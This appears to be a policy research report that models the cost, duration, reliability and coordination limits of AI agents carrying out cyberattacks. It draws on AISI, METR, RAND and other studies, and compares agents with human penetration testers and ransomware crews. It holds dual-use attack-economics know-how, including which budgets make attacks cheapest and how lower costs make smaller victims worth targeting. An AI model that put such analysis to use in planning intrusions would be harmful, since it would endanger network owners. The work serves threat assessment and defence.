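The formula also assumes that every attempt has an independent chance of success. antirez, a programmer and blogger, argues that this often isn't so. Different runs of a model explore different possibilities, but eventually there are no new ones left, and after that the limit is the model's intelligence. His example is the OpenBSD flaw, which depends on a combination of errors. When he tried weaker models on it, they sometimes pointed to one of the errors but never identified how the errors worked together, so more runs would only have produced more false reports.

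In METR's software tests, repeated runs of one model on one task usually ended the same way, so an average success rate across tasks can be badly misleading. Suppose a model succeeds 20 percent of the time on half the tasks in a test and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 10 percent, so at $10 an attempt, dividing the cost per attempt by that rate gives $100 per success. The true cost is $50 per success on the tasks it can do, and no budget is large enough for the rest. The analyst should therefore calculate the cost separately for each task.

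*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. On medical questions, splitting the budget raised the success rate by 28 percentage points. On tasks where the model works step by step in a computing environment, as it does in hacking, the gain was only 3 to 6 points. Newer models gained less than older ones, and a few did worse with ten short attempts. The comparison didn't include hacking tasks, but it suggests that an attacker with a fixed budget should usually let a good model keep working rather than start again.

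### AI agents and paid testers on the same network

Lin and colleagues' December 2025 study provides the most direct comparison of costs. Ten cybersecurity professionals and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The university had agreed to the test, and its IT staff let through activity that they would normally have blocked.

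The researchers also built agent software called ARTEMIS. A supervising model assigns tasks to up to eight sub-agents at once, and a separate component checks that each reported flaw is relevant and reproducible. One configuration used GPT-5 for everything. The other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

Each finding earned points for technical difficulty and for severity. The best human tester came first with 111.4 points, and the mixed configuration of ARTEMIS came second with 95.2. The GPT-5 configuration scored 53.2, ahead of five of the ten human testers. GPT-5 did much worse in other agent software, beating only two testers in OpenAI's Codex.

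Over 16 hours, the GPT-5 configuration cost $291.47, or $18.21 an hour, and the mixed configuration cost $944.07, or $59 an hour. The average US tester earns $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour. On hourly cost alone, the GPT-5 configuration was 70 percent cheaper than a tester, and the mixed configuration cost almost the same as one.

The amount of work done in an hour can vary, though. If ARTEMIS ran twice as many sub-agents and finished in half the time, its hourly cost would double while the cost of its findings stayed the same. The published scores allow an estimate of the cost per result. Lin and colleagues scored only the agents' first ten hours, to match the human testers, so the table uses the cost of ten hours for each agent and tester.

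| Participant | Cost per hour | Valid findings | Points | Cost per valid finding | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $18 | 6 | 53.2 | $30 | $3.40 |
| ARTEMIS with mixed models | $59 | 9 | 95.2 | $66 | $6.20 |
| Average tester, at salary | $60 | 6.9 | 61.2 | $87 | $9.80 |
| Average tester, at the $2,000 fee | $200 | 6.9 | 61.2 | $290 | $33 |
| Best tester, at salary | $60 | 13 | 111.4 | $46 | $5.40 |

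The mixed configuration cost about the same per hour as the average tester but a third less per point. The best tester was cheaper per point than the mixed configuration, but had studied the network before the timed test began, so the true cost was higher. The cost depends more on whether testers are priced by salary or by fee than on whether a human or a machine does the work. The average tester's findings cost about three times as much as the GPT-5 configuration's at salary, and nearly ten times as much at the fee.

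The agents' costs also leave out human work. Five of the GPT-5 configuration's 11 reports were wrong, compared with two of the testers' 71. If a reviewer earning $60 an hour spent half an hour checking each report, the cost per valid finding would rise from $30 to $85 for the GPT-5 configuration and from $87 to $118 for the average tester. A researcher also watched the agents constantly in case they did something unsafe. A company testing its own network would probably want to pay for that supervision, but a criminal might not.

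The models in the study are well out of date, so its prices are a poor guide to what agents cost now. The salary comparison also favors the agents in one respect. Lin and colleagues convert $18.21 an hour into $37,876 a year, but an agent left on one network would run out of things to find well before the year ended.

### What the AI Security Institute's runs cost

In July 2026, AISI published prices for runs on its company network with a budget of 100 million tokens. A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With models that anyone can download, a run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

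These are prices of attempts. None of the four models completed the network, so the cost per success can't be calculated, but the failures set a lower limit on it. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26 percent, so a success would probably cost at least $330 with Opus 4.6 and at least $4.60 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The limit for DeepSeek is so low because ten runs cost only about $12 in total. Irregular recommends that evaluators report how much they spent on a task before giving up, since failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence than failure after $2. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run, but every run would fail if the model lacks the skill for one of the later steps. It may lack that skill, since on average it got less far through the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model than either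 Opus.

The institute also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On these tasks, a success costs the same as an attempt, apart from any cost of checking.

| Pair | Closed model, per task | Open model, per task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |

The savings may not carry over to harder work. Tasks that both models always solve are probably among the easier ones, and the cheaper model may not be able to do harder ones at all.

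### How $85 became $12,500

A much higher price for the same kind of run has circulated since April. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, put the cost of one attempt by Claude Mythos Preview at $12,500 and the cost of the institute's ten attempts at $125,000. Crosley, who had used the figure in the title of an earlier version of his article, later worked out that Breunig had charged all 100 million tokens at $125 per million, the price of Mythos Preview's output tokens.

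An agent writes only a small part of the tokens it uses, because at each step it rereads the whole record of its work, including earlier commands and their results. Providers charge less for reading than for writing, and much less for text they have recently processed and stored (cached input). Doubleword's *GLM 5.3*, a price list for that model, gives $4.40 per million tokens for output, $1.40 for new input and 28 cents for cached input. If 95 million of a run's 100 million tokens were cached, 4 million were new input and 1 million were output, the run would cost about $37. If all 100 million tokens were charged at the output rate, it would cost $440.

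At the institute's prices, an $85 run averages 85 cents per million tokens, although Opus 4.6 costs $5 per million for new input and $25 for output. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can turn their capabilities into cheap, scalable artifacts, counts cached input at a tenth the cost of new input. If that ratio holds here, at least 92 percent of the tokens in the run must have been cached.

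Mythos Preview's list prices were five times those of Opus, so Crosley estimates that a run cost a few hundred dollars. Five times $85 is $425, about a thirtieth of Breunig's figure. The institute hasn't published a price for any run that completed this network. At an estimated $425 per run, a success cost about $1,400 when the model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and about $700 after a newer version reached six of ten. At Breunig's price, a success would cost about $42,000 and $21,000, respectively.

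The correction changes who can afford the work. At $21,000, a success would exceed the budget of an OC2 operation, but at $700 it fits within OC1's. Twenty hours of a US tester's time cost about $1,200 at salary, so the model went from slightly more expensive than a person to clearly cheaper within about a month. Crosley reports that the later Mythos 5 and 5.1 cost two-fifths as much per token, so a run that used the same number of tokens would cost about $170.

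Breunig used his figure to argue that defenders have to spend more on finding flaws in their systems than attackers do. That argument doesn't depend on the exact price, because cheaper tokens reduce both sides' costs. But it requires extra spending to keep producing results, and antirez disputes that it will. He thinks better models and earlier access to them will decide the contest, rather than the number of tokens each side can buy.

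### Why the hardest tasks cost so much more

Spending more raises the success rate on hacking tasks, but each additional percentage point costs more than the one before. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular in March 2026, reports that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens used. Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same amount, as on the institute's ranges.

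The institute illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. A logarithmic curve through those points rises by 5.4 percentage points each time the token budget doubles. The costs below use the Opus rate of 85 cents per million tokens and assume that each attempt uses its whole budget.

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
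|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $1.70 | $34 |
| 4 million | 10% | $3.40 | $33 |
| 8 million | 16% | $6.80 | $43 |
| 16 million | 21% | $13.60 | $64 |
| 50 million | 30% | $42.50 | $142 |

At 1 million tokens, this curve has already reached zero, so the cost per success is infinite. The cost is lowest at around 3 or 4 million tokens and rises after that. The institute found the same pattern on difficult challenges. Very short attempts end before the model can finish, and in very long ones most of the money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. Real costs are lower than in the table because successful runs stop early. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the institute's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

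The cheapest budget suits an attacker who will take any success, since the tasks solved with it are mostly the easier ones. It is no use to someone with one hard task that needs a long attempt. About 8 percent of the institute's tasks were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. If the curve continued the same way, raising the success rate from 30 to 50 percent would take about 660 million tokens, or $560 per attempt and $1,100 per success. Paying eight times as much for each success makes sense only if failures hurt the attacker in some other way.

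AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing, reports that the longer a task takes a skilled person, the more tokens an agent needs, even in the successful run that used the fewest. No model completed the company network, which takes an expert 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. At the Opus rate, 30 million tokens cost about $25, or $1.30 per hour of expert work.

The briefing gives conflicting evidence on whether that hourly price rises for longer tasks, which matters a great deal for attacks that take weeks or months. It reports a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. If token use follows this law, a task ten times as long takes five to ten times as many tokens, so the price per expert-hour stays the same or falls by up to half. But the briefing also gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. On those figures,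 token use grows much faster than human time, so the price per expert-hour rises. The institute has yet to publish the full analysis, so an analyst shouldn't assume that the $1.30 applies to a 1,000-hour operation.

The time horizon also depends on the budget, as Lyptus Research's comparison of token limits suggested. For the best models, the institute estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, a twentyfold increase in spending, lengthens the 80 percent horizon about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is slightly longer than the longest task in the test, so it relies partly on extrapolating the fitted curve. Estimated progress over the past year is also about 60 percent faster with the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

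McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models also need fewer output tokens for the hacking tasks they can solve. Running costs therefore fall even when prices per token don't. Irregular warns that a challenge costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests publishing token counts next to dollar amounts so that readers can update the price.

### How lower costs widen the choice of victims

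A lower cost per attempt makes smaller victims worth attacking, as Irregular argues. SaferAI's example of a ransomware crew shows how large the effect could be. The crew spends an average of 34 hours on an attempt, which is about $490 of labor at a salary of $30,000 a year. Only about 3 percent of attempts end in a payment, so the average ransom has to exceed $16,000 to cover the labor.

If a model could do the same work equally well for $85 an attempt, the average ransom would need to exceed only about $2,800. That figure covers only the model's bill, not servers, the ransomware supplier's share or the people who negotiate. Even so, a firm that could not pay $16,000 might well be able to pay $3,000.

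## Team coordination and time that cannot be compressed

Adding up the expert-hours of separate tasks gives the labor in an operation, but not how long it will take or how likely it is to succeed. Some tasks can't start until others finish, and an early failure can ruin everything after it. A team also has to coordinate, and no list of hacking tasks includes that work.

The simplest estimate of duration comes from *Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems with Advanced Persistent Threats*, the ERA study that put the labor in an attack on a high-value target at 10,000 hours or more:

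duration = workload ÷ (number of agents × speed)

An agent's speed is expressed as a multiple of a person's. One agent at 100 times human speed would finish 10,000 hours of human work in 100 hours, and so would 100 agents at human speed. The study assumes that each agent has roughly the skills of a person, so the formula applies only if the agents can do all of the work.

In 2023, the study suggested that models could reasonably be expected to work at five times human speed in a decade. GPT-5.5 has since solved a reverse-engineering challenge roughly 70 times faster than an expert. But an hour-long network scan takes just as long when a model starts it, so a speedup measured on one task doesn't carry over to a whole operation.

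### Adding serial time

The formula implies that enough agents could finish any operation in minutes. To correct this, an analyst can add serial time, the part of an operation's duration that more workers or faster workers can't shorten. With *W* for the workload, *S* for serial time, *N* for the number of agents and *V* for their speed:

duration = S + (W − S) ÷ (N × V)

Suppose the workload is 10,000 hours, of which 500 (an invented figure) are serial, and N × V is 100. The work then takes 500 + 95 = 595 hours, or about 25 days, instead of the roughly four days it would take with no serial time. Ten times as many agents would save fewer than 90 hours, and no number of agents could bring the total below 500.

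This is a version of Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a job gets when more processors share it. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the case where 95 percent of a job can run in parallel, which limits the speedup to 20 times however many processors are added. The example has the same proportions, so its 100-fold increase in capacity makes the operation only 17 times faster.

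Subtracting *S* from *W* treats serial time as labor, which is correct if someone has to work throughout it. If the attackers are only waiting, the workload is still the full 10,000 hours and the duration is 600 hours, which is a negligible five hours longer. But the 500 hours of waiting should never be counted as replaced labor, because nobody would have been paid for them.

The formula also treats more agents and faster agents as interchangeable, which they aren't when each step depends on the one before. Suppose 1,000 of the remaining 9,500 hours consist of such steps, so that only one agent at a time can work on them. A single agent at 100 times human speed finishes the operation in 595 hours, while a hundred agents at human speed need 1,585, because the dependent steps alone take them 1,000. An estimate of duration should therefore give the number of agents and their speed separately.

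### What attackers wait for

Attackers sometimes have to wait for the target to act. In the SolarWinds operation, the attackers were testing code by October 2019, and victims didn't download the infected update until spring 2020. The attackers presumably worked for some of those months, but once the update was out, they had to wait for each victim to install it.

An attack's timing can also depend on a scheduled event. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, discusses cyberattacks in support of military invasions. These attacks have to be synchronized with the rest of the campaign, so hackers who finish preparing a month early still have to wait for it.

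Attackers may also wait for a quiet period, though the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Because 76 percent of the hours in a week fall outside a 40-hour working week, attackers who chose their times at random would act outside business hours about 76 percent of the time. Sophos (2025), a security company's review of more than 400 cases, found that attackers released 83 percent of ransomware outside the victim's business hours. The next edition put the figure at 88 percent, and at 79 percent for data theft, according to THISDAY's *Sophos Report* (2026). The data theft figure is almost the same as random timing would produce, and the ransomware figures are not far above it.

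Operations take longer when agents have to wait for human approval. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, operators approved the main steps. If an operator works eight hours a day and requests arrive at random times, the average request waits more than five hours. Twenty approvals would add about 107 hours, more than the 95 hours the agents work in the example above.

An attacker could avoid those delays by letting the agents decide, but some attackers have reasons not to. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* argues that cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation partly because humans could pause, redirect or abort them. A state that wants to keep that control has to accept some delay, while a criminal may care much less about keeping it.

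While agents wait on one target, they can also work on another. An attacker with 30 targets, each like the one in the example, would need 17,850 hours to attack them one after another. If the waiting periods overlapped, the same agents could finish in roughly 3,350 hours, or about 112 per target. Serial time therefore protects a particular victim for a while but does little to limit how many victims a group can attack in a year.

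### Measured durations

Security companies measure how quickly intruders move through a network. CrowdStrike (2025, 2026) reports "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine they control to a second. Sophos measures how long intruders take to reach Active Directory, the system that manages accounts on most corporate Windows networks, and how long they take to start stealing data.

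| Interval | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First machine to second | 48 minutes on average in 2024, 29 minutes in 2025 | CrowdStrike |
| First action to first attempt on Active Directory | 11 hours (median) in 2024, 3.4 hours in the next report | Sophos, THISDAY |
| Start of the attack to theft of data | 73 hours (median) in 2024 | Sophos |
| SolarWinds, from testing code to discovery | 14 months | ERA study |

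The first three intervals all begin near the start of the intrusion, so adding them would count the same hours more than once. They also measure elapsed time rather than labor. A 73-hour intrusion might contain six hours of one person's work, or the work of five people in shifts.

These figures are not serial time either, since they include the intruders' work as well as their waiting. The fastest cases are a better guide to how much waiting is unavoidable. CrowdStrike's shortest breakout time in 2025 was 27 seconds, and *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of entry. Those victims may have been unusually easy targets, but the cases show that a theft doesn't have to involve days of waiting. Much of the typical 73 hours is probably time that people spent working, sleeping or dealing with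 other victims, and agents could remove most of it.

Espionage campaigns are different because staying in the network is part of their purpose. Just Security cites the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks taking security clearance files. Faster agents don't shorten this stay, because a spy who wants to read future emails must still be in the network when they are sent.

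Much of a campaign's length comes before the intrusion. CNAS writes that sophisticated attacks require "months of planning and thousands of hours of labor", and that human timelines often limit what attackers can do. The ERA study also places most of the workload before the intrusion, when attackers study the target, acquire infrastructure and write malware. This time is mostly spent working rather than waiting, so sufficiently capable agents could shorten it greatly, as CNAS expects. An analyst who treated all 14 months of SolarWinds as serial time would greatly underestimate how much AI could speed up a similar operation.

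### How reliability falls over a long operation

A longer operation has more places to go wrong. Claude Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's 20-hour company network in six of ten attempts. If failures strike at a constant rate, an operation ten times as long is like ten of these networks in a row:

0.6^10 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 percent

Two hundred hours is only slightly more than the labor in an OC2 operation, so on this assumption the model would almost never complete one without help.

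McFadyen and colleagues describe the network's 32 steps as forming nine milestones. If all the steps were equally hard, a 60 percent overall success rate would require 98.4 percent at each step, or 94.5 percent at each milestone. Even at 99 percent per step, the chance of getting every step right falls below half at 69 steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

The constant failure rate comes from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), which found that it fitted METR's results on 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve. In this model, an agent's 50 percent time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-day task has a 25 percent chance of completing a two-day task.

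Ord tested the model on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A constant rate predicts that the 80 percent horizon will be 32 percent as long as the 50 percent horizon. METR had measured an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25 percent, which Ord considered close enough for such noisy data. The model fit people less well. They succeeded at half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, from which the model predicts a success rate of about 6 percent at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different abilities.

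Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra number, the shape *k*, that lets the failure rate change during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and abandoned the constant rate, estimating *k* at around 0.6 for most models.

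With a Weibull curve, the chance of completing the operation that is ten times as long is 0.6^(10^k). The table also includes METR's curve, with the slope of 0.7 used earlier.

| Assumption | Chance of completing 200 hours |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 1.7% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 13% |
| METR's curve, slope 0.7 | 23% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 (the human figure) | 30% |

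The choice of curve changes the estimate by a factor of up to 50, and neither curve clearly fits the data better. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven. The starting figure of 60 percent is also uncertain. Six successes in ten are consistent with a success rate as high as 88 percent, and at that rate even the constant-rate curve would give a 28 percent chance of completing 200 hours.

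### Does the failure rate really fall?

An apparent fall in the failure rate may only reflect differences between tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve, with a slope of 1 or less, would appear exactly as it does if each task had a constant failure rate but some tasks had higher rates than others. The model would fail the hard tasks early, so most of its successes on long tasks would be on easy ones.

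This matters because an operation usually contains both easy and hard work. Suppose a model completes 95 percent of easy 20-hour tasks and 25 percent of hard ones, for an average of 60 percent. If half of all 200-hour tasks consist of ten easy tasks and the other half consist of ten hard ones, the model completes about 30 percent of them. But an operation with five easy tasks and five hard ones succeeds less than 0.1 percent of the time (0.95^5 × 0.25^5), even lower than the constant-rate estimate. The analyst should therefore multiply the success rates of an operation's actual stages when they are known, rather than read a figure off a curve.

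Zhao also used repeated runs to check whether a model's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. In METR's older data, all five leading models found it easier to succeed twice at a task than once at a task twice as long, which suggests that their failure rate rises as a task goes on. The newer data are less clear, and the result disappears if the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed on. No model showed a clearly falling rate in either set. Zhao cautions that the apparent rise could also mean that tasks get harder for models faster than they get longer for people.

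*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports more direct evidence from 23,392 runs by ten models, and it is mixed too. Qwen3 30B succeeded at 75.8 percent of short tasks. If its failure rate per unit of task time were constant, it would succeed at 33 percent of tasks four times as long, but it succeeded at only 22 percent. The paper attributes such gaps to models that persist in an error instead of recovering. But the average success rate of all ten models fell only from 76 to 51 percent, compared with the 34 percent that the same calculation predicts, and it was no lower on the longest tasks. Averaging models of different ability makes the decline look smaller, but probably not by enough to explain this difference.

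### Recovery, retries and single chances

An agent's chance of finishing a long task depends heavily on whether it notices and corrects its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models an agent that makes an error at 3 percent of steps, where each uncorrected error has a 5 percent chance of ending the run at every later step. If the agent never corrects an error, it has about an 11 percent chance of getting through 100 steps. A 10 percent chance of correcting each error at every step raises that to 44 percent, and a 50 percent chance raises it to 77 percent. The paper also cites a study of 2,518 agent runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors.

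Attackers can also repeat a stage that fails. In a chain of ten stages, each with a 60 percent chance of success, three independent tries at every stage would raise the chance of completing the chain from 0.6 percent to 52 percent. If two of the stages allowed only one try, for example because a failure would alert the victim, the chance would drop to 21 percent. Even unlimited tries at the other eight stages couldn't raise it above 36 percent, which is the chance of passing both one-try stages (0.6 × 0.6).

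The stages that allow only one attempt can therefore matter more than the total number of hours. These figures also overstate how much retries help, because real retries aren't fully independent.

### What a team does beyond its members' tasks

A group of hackers has to divide up the work, share findings and keep to a common plan. RAND's person-hours include the time spent on this coordination, because a member of a ten-person crew is still working on the operation during a meeting, but human baselines for test tasks don't. A model could complete every task in an operation while someone else did the coordination.

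The work of coordinating a team can grow much faster than the team itself. Ten people form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950 and 1,000 form 499,500. If everyone has to talk to everyone else, an OC4 team of 100 has 110 times as many lines of communication as an OC3 team of ten. A leader who hands out the work reduces this to one line per member, but then everyone depends on the leader.

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested whether AI agents have similar problems. They gave teams of one to five agents sets of 20 small programming tasks. In some sets, nearly all the tasks were independent, while in others most depended on earlier ones. All agents in a team used the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

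When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median team was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents chose their own tasks, the median was 0.88, so a team was typically slower than one agent. Agents overwrote each other's files and started tasks before their prerequisites were finished. Teams that chose their own tasks had a median of 19 failed software tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned tasks.

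Teams also cost more. On the sets with the most dependent tasks, teams with assigned work used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and were only 1.13 times as fast. If the same ratios applied to an $85 run on the company network, a team would cost nearly $500 and finish about 12 percent sooner.

Larger teams can do even worse. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), each agent holds part of the information needed for an answer, and the agents have to combine it. Teams of two had success rates 15 to 49 percent lower than a single agent that had all the information. On the harder tasks, the rates for teams of 50 were 80 to 100 percent lower. The comparison favors the single agent, because an attacker's information doesn't arrive in one place. But it suggests that agents exploring different parts of a network could each find something useful and still fail to combine what they found.

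*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports less discouraging results. It compared groups of 10 and 20 agents in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping each other. With OpenAI's o3-mini, doubling the group raised completed tasks from 103 to 187, so output per agent fell by only 9 percent. Messages per task rose from 4.4 to 5.9. The larger groups were less efficient with every model, though, and the paper reports that some models that were worse at cooperating broke down completely.

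*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rises with team size and then falls, and attributes the fall to coordination. On algebra questions, the model Qwen2.5-72B scored 61 percent with two agents, 73 percent with four and 65 percent with eight. But the exact percentages fit a test of 51 questions. If the test was that small, eight agents answered only four fewer questions correctly than four agents did.

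The kind of work probably matters more than the number of agents. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that teams do worst when the work is sequential or when everyone has to keep a consistent picture of something shared, such as a codebase. Moving through a victim's network has both features, so adding agents should help much less there than in searching a thousand programs for flaws, which has neither. Better organization can also reduce coordination overhead. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) recommends limiting which agents communicate with each other.

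### Why agents may need less coordination than people

Estimates based on how much time human teams spend coordinating could greatly overstate how much agents would need. Just Security argues that the number of skilled operators often limits today's operations, and that one deployment of highly autonomous agents might do the work of an entire organization. It cites research on Russian cyberattacks in Ukraine, which became cruder within weeks of the invasion as the attackers used up what they had prepared. Agents that could keep preparing new attacks wouldn't run out in the same way.

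Agents also don't need rest. A week has 168 hours, so an agent that works no faster than a person can do 4.2 times as much as someone with a 40-hour week. Three such agents could supply the 6,400 hours of an OC3 operation in less than four months, and three workers need far less coordination than ten. At 70 times human speed, one agent could supply those hours alone in about four days, if it could do every part of the work and never had to wait.

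Adding an agent is also cheap. A person who joins an operation halfway through may need weeks to learn what the others know, but a copy of an agent can start with the original's entire record. New input for Claude Opus 4.6 costs $5 per million tokens, so reading a 100,000-token record costs 50 cents.

Copies of an AI start with the same information, but as soon as they work on different things, each learns things the others don't know, and they have to exchange messages like any other team. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so one is less likely to catch another's error than a colleague with different experience would be.

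The experiments on agent teams mostly used models that are now well out of date, and none involved hacking. They show that coordination can be a burden for agents, but they don't provide a percentage that an analyst could apply to a current model. For comparison, SaferAI halved the number of attempts in its estimate for a human ransomware crew because of the difficulty of coordinating ten people. If agents removed that difficulty, the crew could attempt twice as many attacks, even though each attack would still require the same number of task hours.

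An analyst can handle the uncertainty by reporting the replaced labor with and without coordination. Suppose coordination takes a quarter of an OC3 crew's 6,400 hours (a share invented for illustration). A model that did all the hacking tasks would replace 4,800 hours if people still had to run the operation, and up to 6,400 if the agents could organize themselves.

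## Infrastructure, access and stealth

A count of expert-hours leaves out much of what RAND assumes in its operational capacity levels, such as servers, access to the target, informants and a government's legal protection. A model would not supply these even if it did all the labor in an operation, including coordination.

### What labor and money can supply

An attacker may be able to get some of these inputs through a model's work, or buy them. Others take years of preparation or the powers of a state. The grouping below is a judgment, and some inputs could go in more than one group.

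| Input | Main source | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished flaws | A model's work | Vendors fix flaws, so a stock needs constant replacement |
| Entry to a victim the attacker is free to choose | A model's work | Easiest against weak defenses |
| Servers and rented attack tools | Money | Hosting companies and police can shut them down |
| Stolen logins | Money | Sellers have them only for certain networks |
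| An employee's cooperation | Money, sometimes | Someone with the right access has to agree |
| Large relay networks, which hide where an attack comes from | Neither quickly | New servers are easy to add, but a network that has run unnoticed for years is not |
| Long-standing access to a particular target | Neither quickly | Someone has to have broken in earlier |
| A spy on the target's staff | Neither quickly | Takes as long as hiring and promotion |
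| Legal cover and interception of communications | Neither quickly | Generally requires a government |

AI has probably changed the supply of unpublished flaws the most. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gives $500,000 as an example of the cost of buying or developing a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. That is half an OC3 budget and 50 times an OC2 budget. Two years later, Anthropic's search of OpenBSD produced several dozen findings for under $20,000. Those findings were not in Chrome and are not the same as working exploits, but a group that could never have bought such a flaw may now be able to look for one.

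Access is harder to get when the attacker needs a specific victim. The criminal in Anthropic's extortion case was willing to attack any weak system, so the model's work was enough to find a way in. A group that wants one company's model weights can't switch to an easier target if that company is well defended.

States prepare for this by breaking into networks long before they need access. According to press reports cited by RAND, US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of physical and digital "implants". Even a very fast agent that starts work today can't already have spent two years inside a network.

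An operation that needs several inputs has to wait for the slowest one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a study of when AI developers should release their models' weights, makes this point about parallel requirements in general. If an attacker can get a model today, servers in a week and a well-placed insider in 18 months (invented figures), an attack that needs all three is 18 months away, even if the model's speed doubles.

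### How much of each gap comes from position

RAND's feasibility scores give a rough idea of how much these inputs matter at each level. RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a company's model weights, and scores each from 1 to 5 for every level. The score reflects experts' estimates of the chance that a single operation at that level would succeed using that vector against an average technology company with basic security. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points.

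Adding up the points gained at each step between levels shows how the levels differ. The "technical" column covers RAND's four digital categories and its AI-specific one, including attacks that exploit flaws or steal passwords. Supply chain vectors go through a company's vendors, equipment or third-party code. The "position" column covers physical entry, human intelligence and access to hard-to-reach data or networks, such as wiretaps.

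| Step | Technical (20 vectors) | Supply chain (3) | Position (15) | Share from position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 to OC2 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| OC2 to OC3 | 21 | 5 | 15 | 37% |
| OC3 to OC4 | 14 | 3 | 13 | 43% |
| OC4 to OC5 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 67% |

An OC2 attacker has no advantage in position over an OC1 attacker, so skill and effort account for almost all of the gap between them. Between OC4 and OC5, two-thirds of the gain comes from position. Two individual vectors show the contrast. From OC1 to OC5, the scores for finding and exploiting a single unknown flaw are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5, while those for getting a spy hired are 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5.

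The scale's upper limit explains only part of this. Seven of the technical vectors already score 5, the maximum, at OC4, while none of the position vectors do. But as a group, the technical vectors could still have gained 26 points beyond their OC4 scores and gained 9, while the position vectors could have gained 31 and gained 20. Nine vectors score 1 up to OC3 and higher after that (RAND's text says eight), and seven of the nine depend on position.

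Three of the vectors grouped as technical arguably depend on position too: a large stock of unknown flaws, backdoors planted in security products, and secret material that undermines a security protocol. Counting them as position vectors would raise the position shares of the last three steps to 41, 53 and 73 percent.

The 15 position points between OC2 and OC3 probably overstate what an outside crew can do. For each attack vector, RAND scores a level by its most capable actor, and OC3 includes insiders. OC3's score of 3 for direct physical access to sensitive systems may therefore reflect an employee with a badge rather than a criminal gang.

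The scores also reflect how willing groups are to act. Few would risk an armed break-in even if they could carry one out, and extra labor from a model wouldn't make them more willing.

The experts disagreed most about human intelligence, physical entry and supply chains, and more about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels. The gap of 20 position points between OC4 and OC5 is therefore the least certain figure in the table. It is also the most important one for judging whether labor alone could bring an attacker to the top level.

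An attacker doesn't need every vector. At OC3, 13 of the 38 vectors score 4 or 5, and ten of those are technical or go through the supply chain. A well-staffed group without spies or burglars would have several good ways to make progress against an average company. Position matters more when the target has closed off the technical routes.

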